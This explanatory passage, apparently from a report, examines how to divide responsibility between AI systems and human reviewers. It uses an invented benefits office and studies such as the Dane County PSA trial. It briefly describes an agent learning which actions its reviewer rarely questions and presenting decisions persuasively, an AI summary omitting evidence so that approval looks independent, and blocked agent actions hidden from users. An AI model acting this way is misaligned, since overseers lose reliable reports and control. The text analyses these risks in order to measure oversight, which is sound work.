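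In the benefits office, one in five recommended refusals is wrong. A reviewer who knows only this and confirms a refusal that turns out to be wrong has a blame of 0.2. Chockler and Halpern add that what a person should have known may matter more than what they did know. If the file contained a payslip proving that the claimant was entitled, and the reviewer had an hour, they should have found it and their blame is close to 1. If they had only four seconds, their blame stays at about 0.2. The formula depends on someone else's judgement about what the reviewer should have known, so it makes disagreements about blame more precise without resolving them. It also leaves out intentions, which Chockler and Halpern accept are necessary for judging moral responsibility.

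In a sequence of decisions, a person's blame can also be limited by what they could be expected to foresee. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician may be expected to foresee how a treatment will affect the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond later. Under that assumption, the clinician in the sepsis case would receive 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose judging the AI by the knowledge it ought to have. They consider systems in which the AI makes the decision if it is confident and otherwise flags the case for a person. An error is "avoidable" if the person would have decided correctly alone, and "inevitable" if not. The person is responsible only for inevitable errors that the AI flagged. The AI and whoever designed the flagging are responsible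 for the rest, including inevitable errors that the AI didn't flag. Flagging those would have made no difference, but Qi and colleagues think a responsible AI should always consider asking for help.

They tested the scheme on a system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, with a stronger image model standing in for the doctor.

| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | AI and designer of the flagging |
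| Inevitable, not flagged | 83 | AI and designer of the flagging |
| Inevitable, flagged | 2 | Doctor |

The scheme suits this system because most of the errors never reached the doctor. It gives strange results in the benefits office, where a person sees every claim. The reviewer would have made 40 of the errors in the trial even when working alone. These count as inevitable and flagged, so the reviewer is responsible for them. The 30 errors in which the reviewer abandoned a right answer count as avoidable, so the AI and the designer are responsible. The reviewer would therefore be blamed only for the mistakes they weren't able to prevent. Qi and colleagues also say that their study doesn't cover sequences of decisions.

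Newer work changes what the Shapley value divides, so that it reflects what each party could have prevented. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. Neither brakes, so they crash. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop 20% of the time, and the second would have failed 60% of the time. Mu and Najib measure how much each car's failure to brake raised the chance of a crash, first supposing that the other car had braked and then that it hadn't:

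first car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car is more responsible because it had the better chance of stopping. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither, since the cars would have crashed 12% of the time even if both had braked.

This method can distinguish a reviewer who had four seconds from one who had an hour. Assume that the claimant would certainly have been paid if the AI had recommended approval. Let c be the chance that a reviewer doing their best in the time available would have caught the wrong refusal. The reviewer's carelessness adds nothing to the chance of a wrong refusal if the AI is right, and adds c if the AI is wrong. The reviewer's responsibility is the average of the two, c/2, and the AI has the rest.

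| Reviewer's time | Chance of catching the error (c) | Reviewer | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 90% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Four seconds | 5% | 0.025 | 0.975 |

The values of c are invented, but an office could estimate them by giving reviewers seeded errors under each time limit. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that credit meeting the four Shapley requirements can't depend on alternative ways of reaching the same result. Their proof doesn't rule out this method, because they allow counterfactuals when defining the amounts the rule divides.

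The method has a weakness for judging oversight, because it can leave most of the responsibility unassigned. Suppose an employer had sent the AI false records, so it couldn't have made the right recommendation. The AI's responsibility is then zero, the hurried reviewer's is 0.05, and the other 0.95 is assigned to nobody. The calculation treats the refusal as almost unavoidable, but the office made it so by giving the reviewer only four seconds. An investigator should therefore include whoever set the time limit as another party.

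### Whom do people blame?

People often assign blame without any such calculation. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and the story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 100 (all the person's). In some versions they imagined being the person, and in others they judged someone else.

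| Study | Person judged | Partner is an AI | Partner is human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oneself | 48 | 41 |
| 2, serious error | Someone else | 66 | 51 |
| 2, minor error | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | Oneself | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | Oneself | 56 | 45 |
| 4 | Someone else | 64 | 55 |

In every comparison, people held the person more responsible when the partner was an AI. Even so, participants with an AI partner in the first study put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI.

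Nyilasy and colleagues think people assign more responsibility to the human because they see an AI as less free to choose. In the second study, a statistical analysis linked 5.3 points of the 12-point difference to perceived autonomy. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answer.

Nyilasy and colleagues also regard an even split as the correct answer, which is debatable. In many workplaces the person has the final say, and participants may have sensibly assumed the same here because the story did not specify who did. All the stories concerned bank loans, the researchers did not register their plans in advance, and they measured only what participants said, not whether they would punish anyone.

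People can also judge cause and blame differently. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated an AI as more of a cause of the outcome than the human involved (73 points to 60), but blamed the two about equally (65 and 62). Both kinds of rating changed considerably between the three versions of the scenario, so these averages don't support a general rule about whom people blame.

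### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the human operator bears the moral and legal responsibility for the failure, which protects the technological system.

One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators' actions did make the accident worse and were a cause of it under the but-for test. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers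 had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves.

Elish draws on a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, so her evidence shows how the pattern arises but not how common it is. She does not argue that operators are always blameless. A reviewer who had an hour but never opened the file would deserve a good deal of blame for a wrong refusal.

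The benefits office could test whether it is blaming a reviewer unfairly by giving the same claim to other reviewers under the same conditions, without telling them why. If nearly all of them confirm the refusal in four seconds, the AI and whoever set the time limit are mainly at fault. If most of them catch the error, the office has better reason to hold the original reviewer responsible.

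## Why is it hard to separate human and AI contributions in deployed systems?

The calculations so far relied on an investigator who had found the correct answer for every claim in the invented benefits office. A real office without one would know much less. Its logs would record 1,000 recommendations and 50 overrides, but not which overrides were right, or that the reviewer had let 70 errors through. The 950 confirmed recommendations would show only that the AI and the reviewer ended up agreeing.

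### Incomplete records

Most override logs leave out the circumstances of the decision. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a 2026 discussion on a European Commission web forum, participants argue that many organisations can show that a clinician overrode an AI, but far fewer can show what the clinician saw, which version of the model made the recommendation, or whether it was still possible to intervene. These are opinions rather than survey results, but the distinction is useful. If a reviewer confirms a wrong refusal, the office needs to know whether the payslip was on the screen, which it can find out only if the software recorded that at the time.

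When an organisation uses agents, different companies may also hold different parts of the records. Suppose a software firm builds the benefits office's agent on one of Anthropic's models, and the agent makes 125 tool calls per claim. Anthropic would receive 125,000 calls for 1,000 claims. It would have no reliable way to group them by claim and might not be able to tell that a reviewer checks the results. The office would have the reviewer's decisions, but perhaps not the agent's steps. Neither could work out alone how often the reviewer corrected the agent.

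Anthropic estimates that 73% of the tool calls on its public interface have a human in the loop in some way. The true share may be lower, partly because a transcript can contain the words of someone who isn't directing the agent, such as a claimant's letter, and these could be mistaken for oversight. If all three organisations attached the same case number to their records, they could link the calls to the decisions, but this would also make claimants easier to identify.

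### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even perfect logs would leave out some outcomes. If the office pays a claim, a later check may reveal that the claimant wasn't entitled to the money. If it refuses, the claimant may give up, and nobody learns whether the refusal was right. The decisions therefore determine which outcomes anyone observes, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

In the invented figures, the office pays 710 claims and later discovers that 40 of them were invalid. It would conclude that about 94% of its payments were correct, but it wouldn't know about the 50 entitled people among the 290 it refused. Suppose the office then becomes stricter and refuses another 100 claims, 80 of them valid. The known errors fall from 40 to 20, while the wrong refusals rise from 50 to 130. Its records would show an improvement, even though its total mistakes had risen from 90 to 150.

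Appeals reveal some wrong refusals, but people who appeal may differ from those who don't, for example by having better documents, more time or a lawyer. An AI that wrongly refused people who rarely appeal would look more accurate than one that wrongly refused the same number of people who often appeal.

### Control over what the reviewer sees

The AI can also influence which cases and facts reach the person. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, uses an automated classifier to review agent actions that need a judgement about context. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and sends the agent an explanation. The agent can often narrow the action or choose another tool, so many blocks never reach the user. The company reports that about 7% of chats lead to an interruption.

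When a classifier screens an agent's actions before they reach the user, it spares the user many routine requests but makes the user's approvals hard to interpret. A user who approves everything may be inattentive, or the classifier and the agent may have already removed everything worth rejecting. The record of the user's decisions also omits any harmful action that the classifier allowed.

Suppose the benefits AI decides easy claims alone and sends only doubtful ones to the reviewer. If 50 of its 100 errors are among the doubtful claims and the reviewer catches 15, the reviewer's sensitivity, calculated from the reviewer's own records, is 30%, but this covers only the claims the AI sent. The office as a whole catches 15% of the errors, because nobody looks at the other 50.

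An AI can also influence a reviewer's decision by choosing which facts the reviewer sees. If the AI writes a summary that leaves out a payslip, a reviewer who reads only the summary may have good reasons to agree with the AI's recommendation. The agreement would appear in the log as independent confirmation, although the AI supplied both the recommendation and the evidence for it.

### Mutual adaptation

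Human and AI contributions can also become part of each other over time. Suppose the office retrains its AI on the 1,000 final decisions. Of these, 90 were wrong, and 70 of those began as AI mistakes that the reviewer confirmed. Those 70 would appear in the training data as human judgements, so the new AI would learn its predecessor's mistakes.

The new AI would also learn from the reviewer's corrections. If it reproduced every past decision on similar claims, its accuracy would rise from 90% to 91%, and the reviewer would have no reason to overrule it more often. If the reviewer's decisions stayed the same, their share of influence would fall from 0.31 to zero, even though the AI's improvement came entirely from their corrections.

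An agent trained to win approval might learn which actions its reviewer rarely questions. Approvals would rise whether the agent was making better decisions or just describing them more persuasively. Telling the two apart would require evidence from outside the approval process, such as checks by someone whose decisions were never in the training data.

People also adapt by learning where the AI fails, trusting it more or losing skills they no longer practise. The product affects their behaviour too. Some of the apparent caution of new Claude Code users, for example, may come from a default setting they haven't changed. Anthropic describes the autonomy its agents exercise as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". An estimate of the user's contribution therefore applies only to that user with that model and product, and may change if any of them changes.

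### Changing models, staff and cases

The "AI" named in a log can be a different system from one month to the next. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that any result belongs to the combination of the model, the software around it (the harness), the environment it works in, and the user or institution that delegates the task. It cites SWE-agent, a coding system whose developers found that the design of the agent's commands and feedback materially affected its behaviour. A log that records only the model's name would not show such a change.

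Performance can also change when nobody updates anything. Gaube and colleagues point to model drift, in which a system's performance declines over time. At the benefits office, the AI might get worse because a new kind of employment produces payslips that it has rarely seen.

A changing caseload can hide an improvement as easily as it can create a decline:

| | Simple claims: share | Simple claims: correct | Difficult claims: share | Difficult claims: correct | All claims: correct |
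|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 80% | 95% | 20% | 75% | 91% |
| Autumn | 70% | 97% | 30% | 77% | 91% |

Accuracy rose by two percentage points on both easy and difficult claims, but overall accuracy stayed the same because a larger share of the autumn claims were difficult. If the office had updated the AI and hired a new reviewer during the summer, separating claims by difficulty would show the improvement but not which change caused it.

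### Several agents on one case

An outcome has more possible explanations when several AI agents and people handle the same case. Suppose one agent collects a claimant's records and notes that the office must wait for an employer to confirm a date before deciding. A second agent summarises this as "confirmation pending". A third recommends refusing the claim, and a human reviewer approves the refusal after seeing only the recommendation. In the log, the mistake would appear to come from the third agent and the reviewer, although the second agent had already left out the instruction to wait.

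*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes an experiment designed to locate such losses. Its main part has 1,296 runs across six model configurations. In all of them, the model had correctly identified the constraint when it had the full context, so a failure to understand the original instruction can't explain later violations. The experiment varies how the constraint passes from one agent to the next, while permissions and the labels for possible actions stay the same. For example, one agent might compress the constraint into a note, absorb it into a plan, or leave it for another agent to deal with.

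One part of the experiment replays the same 64 hand-off notes through two different ways of carrying out the task, so the notes can't explain any difference in the results. Researchers can measure a note's effect by changing the note and keeping the way of carrying out the task the same. The benefits office could use this method on its agents because it can rerun software from a saved state. A human reviewer would remember the claim, so the office would need to give the different versions to different reviewers.

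### Study designs that can separate the contributions

An organisation can overcome some of these obstacles by planning how it collects data. It can hide the AI's recommendation in randomly chosen cases, ask reviewers for their own judgement before they see the recommendation, assign cases to reviewers at random, introduce the AI in stages, or have someone independently check a sample of decisions.

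Hiding the recommendation at random measures its effect on people's decisions. It can also show whether the recommendation makes decisions more accurate, even when nobody learns the outcome of a refusal. Suppose the benefits office handles 2,000 claims and hides the recommendation in half of them:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, later found entitled | 610 | 670 |
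| Paid, later found not entitled | 40 | 40 |
| Refused, entitlement unknown | 350 | 290 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Let N be the number of entitled claimants in each group. The office doesn't know N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The number of entitled people refused is whatever remains after subtracting those who were paid:

hidden: N − 610

shown: N − 670

difference: (N − 610) − (N − 670) = 60

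N cancels out and the number of wrong payments is the same in both groups, so showing the recommendation prevented 60 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims. This is the six-point improvement from 85% to 91%, which the office found without knowing either percentage. The missing outcomes make the estimate less precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, about 75% wider than if the office knew every correct answer.

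The method makes two important assumptions. The first is that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the reviewer's decision, which might not hold if claimants behaved differently after learning what the AI had recommended. The second is that seeing recommendations on some claims does not change how reviewers decide the others. If a reviewer learned the AI's habits from half the claims and applied them to the rest, the two groups would become more alike and the office would underestimate the AI's effect.

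Recording the reviewer's judgement before they see the AI's recommendation shows which recommendations changed their mind. This method is reliable only if committing to an answer doesn't affect the final decision, which is doubtful. The office could test for such an effect by requiring a first judgement on a random half of claims and comparing the final decisions with those on the other half.

Randomly assigning cases to reviewers can reveal differences between the reviewers. Suppose a strict reviewer pays 650 of 1,000 claims, 620 of them valid, while a lenient colleague pays 800 of 1,000, 705 of them valid. The calculation that removes N also works here. The strict reviewer refuses 85 more valid claims but makes 65 fewer wrong payments, which adds up to 20 more mistakes. If both reviewers saw the AI's recommendations, the comparison shows how much the choice of reviewer matters, but it doesn't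 isolate the AI's contribution. The comparison also fails if reviewers can swap difficult claims.

An organisation with several offices can estimate the effect of introducing an AI by giving it to some offices before others. If accuracy rises from 84% to 90% in an office with the AI, and from 85% to 87% in one still waiting, the estimated effect is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. This assumes that the offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is easier to defend if a lottery decides the order. The estimate includes the effects of training, new procedures and the ways people adapt, so it measures the effect of the whole arrangement. The comparison can also show whether the effect lasts. When a large Texas county introduced a pretrial risk assessment overnight, detention fell by 8.5%, but the change lasted no more than two months. Updates complicate the comparison because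 offices that join in June may receive a different AI from those that joined in January.

The simplest way to find errors that both the AI and the reviewer missed is to have a second reviewer check the decisions independently. If the office rechecked 200 of the 950 confirmed recommendations and found 15 wrong, it could estimate that the 950 included between 44 and 114 errors. This estimate depends on the second reviewer's accuracy. A second reviewer who was wrong 5% of the time would report about 24 errors instead of 15, mostly because they would mark some correct decisions as wrong. The second reviewer also shouldn't see the recommendation or the original decision, or they may repeat the same mistake.

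| Design | What it identifies | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the recommendation at random | The recommendation's effect on decisions and accuracy | It affects outcomes only through the decision and doesn't influence other cases |
| Record the reviewer's judgement first | Cases in which the recommendation changed the reviewer's mind | Committing to an answer doesn't alter the final decision |
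| Assign cases to reviewers at random | Differences between reviewers | Reviewers can't choose or swap cases |
| Introduce the AI in stages | The effect of the whole arrangement, including adaptation | Offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount |
| Re-review a random sample | The error rate, including errors that both parties missed | The second reviewer is accurate and hasn't seen the earlier answers |

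The designs work best together. Re-review can show that 70 errors passed, but not whether the AI caused them. Hiding the recommendation can show its effect without giving the total number of errors. Seeding errors helps estimate how many mistakes the reviewer would catch, but not how many real mistakes occur.

### A trial in pretrial release

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether an arrested person must pay a deposit, called cash bail, to be released. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors, based on age and criminal history, to score the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The PSA is much simpler than a modern AI model.

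The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the PSA. They counted cash bail as a mistake if the person wouldn't have committed a new crime after release without payment, and release without payment as a mistake if the person committed one. They faced the selective labels problem because they could observe how people behaved after release without payment, but not how those required to pay cash bail would have behaved if released without payment.

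The published analysis covers 1,891 cases that the researchers class as first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The label doesn't mean that nobody had been arrested before, since the data include past charges and convictions. A longer 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the same comparison of the judge's decisions with the recommendations:

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
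|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Release | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Release | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% of cases with it, so showing it increased agreement by only 5.6 points. An auditor who saw only the cases with the PSA might credit it with much more influence. The recommendation mostly affected who had to pay cash bail, since the overall rate hardly changed, at 25.2% without the PSA and 25.6% with it.

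The PSA was never used alone to decide a case, but the researchers could calculate its recommendation for every case. When it agreed with the judge, both were right or both were wrong, so those cases didn't affect the comparison between them. When it recommended cash bail and the judge released the person, the researchers could observe what happened. The only unknown outcomes that mattered were for people the judge didn't release but the PSA would have.

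The benefits office can use the same method to compare its AI with its reviewers. When reviewers saw the AI's recommendations, they refused 20 claims that it would have paid. If all 20 were valid, the AI alone would make ten fewer mistakes per 1,000 claims than the two together. If none were valid, it would make 30 more. The office therefore can't tell whether the reviewers improve on the AI alone. But the AI alone would make 30 to 70 fewer mistakes per 1,000 claims than reviewers without it, so the office can be fairly confident, sampling error aside, that the AI is more accurate than they are.

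In Dane County, the unknown group was 7.4% of the cases in which the judge saw the PSA. Each unknown case could be an error by either the judge or the PSA, so the range for the difference in their error rates is at most about 15 percentage points wide.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. If the PSA had decided alone, it would have required cash bail unnecessarily in significantly more cases than the judge did. When the outcome measured was new crime, the judge did significantly better than the PSA if unnecessary cash bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At the lower ratios tested, the comparison was inconclusive.

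They also asked the language model Llama 3 to make recommendations from the same information as the PSA. Its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions. This result is weak evidence about current models, and the judge may have learned things at the hearing that were missing from Llama's data. But it shows that researchers can use the method to evaluate an AI that nobody used in the trial, provided they can calculate what it would have recommended in every case.

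In one analysis, the best way to combine the judge with the PSA was to show the judge the PSA only when several serious risk factors were present. Even this policy would have reduced the error rate by just one percentage point compared with never showing it.

The full trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the PSA changed decisions modestly but had no significant effect on new crimes, missed court dates or time in jail. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, judges released 45% without payment when they saw the PSA, compared with 58% when they didn't. Across all scores, 28% of people in the PSA group committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group.

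Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA may have predicted risk poorly in Dane County, and the type of release may rarely have affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released without payment but not if required to pay bail. If so, even perfect recommendations could have prevented little crime. This also makes Ben-Michael and colleagues' definition of a mistake look less adequate, because it counts cash bail as correct for someone who would have offended whether or not they had to pay.

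The trial can't fully isolate the judge's contribution either. The prosecution and defence saw the PSA when the judge did and may have changed their arguments, so the comparison measures the PSA's effect on the whole hearing. The judge may also have learned from hearings with the PSA and used that knowledge in hearings without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first-arrest cases to make such spillovers less likely, and they cite evidence consistent with there being none, but they can't rule them out.

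### Field trials of agents

Agents are harder to study because they may take dozens of steps, and a person who intervenes at any step can change everything that follows. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to future work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview-style exploration of how developers supervise software agents, notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. Researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real work.

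*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The company randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups, which handled 680,676 chats over 17 days in August 2024. In one group, 302 workers supervised an AI agent on the chats it was eligible to handle and dealt with the rest themselves. The other 345 workers handled every chat themselves.

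Assigning whole workers to one group or the other keeps the comparison from being distorted when someone learns from the AI in one chat and uses that knowledge in the next. It also captures indirect effects. A worker who watches several AI chats may have less attention for the chats they handle themselves, so a fair comparison has to include both kinds. Pay may also matter, because Alibaba adjusted pay for quality on chats the AI couldn't handle but paid by volume on those it could. Workers with both kinds open therefore had a financial reason to concentrate on their own chats.

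The experiment compares people working alone with people supervising an agent, but it has no group in which the agent worked unsupervised. Good results in the supervised chats could therefore mean that the agent needed no help or that workers repeatedly stepped in to fix its mistakes. The experiment also lasted seventeen days, which is too short to show whether workers lose their skills.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a trial with separate human and AI groups. The trial ran on 100 shopping sites between May and September 2026 and randomly showed visitors no agent, a sales agent called Javo, or an agent built on a leading general-purpose model. On 20 of the sites, some visitors could chat with human staff instead. Both AI agents had the same chat window, greeting and tools, so any difference in their results should reflect the model.

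The human and AI groups still weren't completely separate, because the AI agents could pass a customer to a person. The researchers would need to report how often this happened before crediting sales to the AI alone. The comparison with staff also used the purchase rate among visitors who engaged with the chat. The agents introduced themselves as AI, and if this put some visitors off, those who stayed may have been more willing to buy than those who talked to a person. Comparing purchase rates among all visitors assigned to each group would avoid this bias.

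The trial has no group in which a person supervises an agent, so neither field trial measures all three conditions: people alone, agents alone, and the two together. A company could measure all three by randomly assigning each case to one of them, or by removing supervision from randomly chosen low-risk steps.

### Withholding the AI or the human

Each of these trials withholds help from people who might have benefited. In the benefits office's trial, 110 entitled people would go without money in the group with hidden recommendations, compared with 50 in the other group. Such a trial is easiest to justify when nobody yet knows whether the AI helps, or when the office can't give it to every reviewer at once. If early results show a large difference, the office should stop the trial.

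Refusing to run a trial also has risks, because everyone may then receive an AI that doesn't help. The county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that from January 2020 all eligible defendants in custody would have a PSA at their first hearing. The final report, four years later, found no benefit. Alibaba extended its agent to all workers the day after its experiment ended. Both organisations gave up their comparison group before anyone could measure long-term effects. They could have kept one by continuing to withhold the AI in a small share of cases.

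The office can also reduce the harm by having a second reviewer check every refusal before it takes effect. At 12 minutes per file, this would take 70 hours for the 350 refusals made without a recommendation and 58 hours for the 290 made with one. Many people who would otherwise be wrongly refused would get their money, and the office would learn most of the outcomes it would otherwise never see.

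Consent is more difficult because the trial depends on claimants not changing their behaviour according to whether the reviewer saw a recommendation. The office could tell everyone about the trial without telling each person which group they were in, much as medical trials do.

Withholding human review is usually harder to defend than withholding the AI. A refusal with no human involvement may breach the GDPR, and the claimant would lose a safeguard they expect. The method used in Dane County avoids this by calculating what the AI would have done, but it gives a range instead of a single figure. If the office needs a more exact answer, it could begin by skipping review for a random half of the 700 recommended approvals, where a mistake costs public money but leaves nobody without income. Based on the invented figures, this would save 70 hours of work and prevent about five wrong refusals,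 but let through about five more wrong payments.
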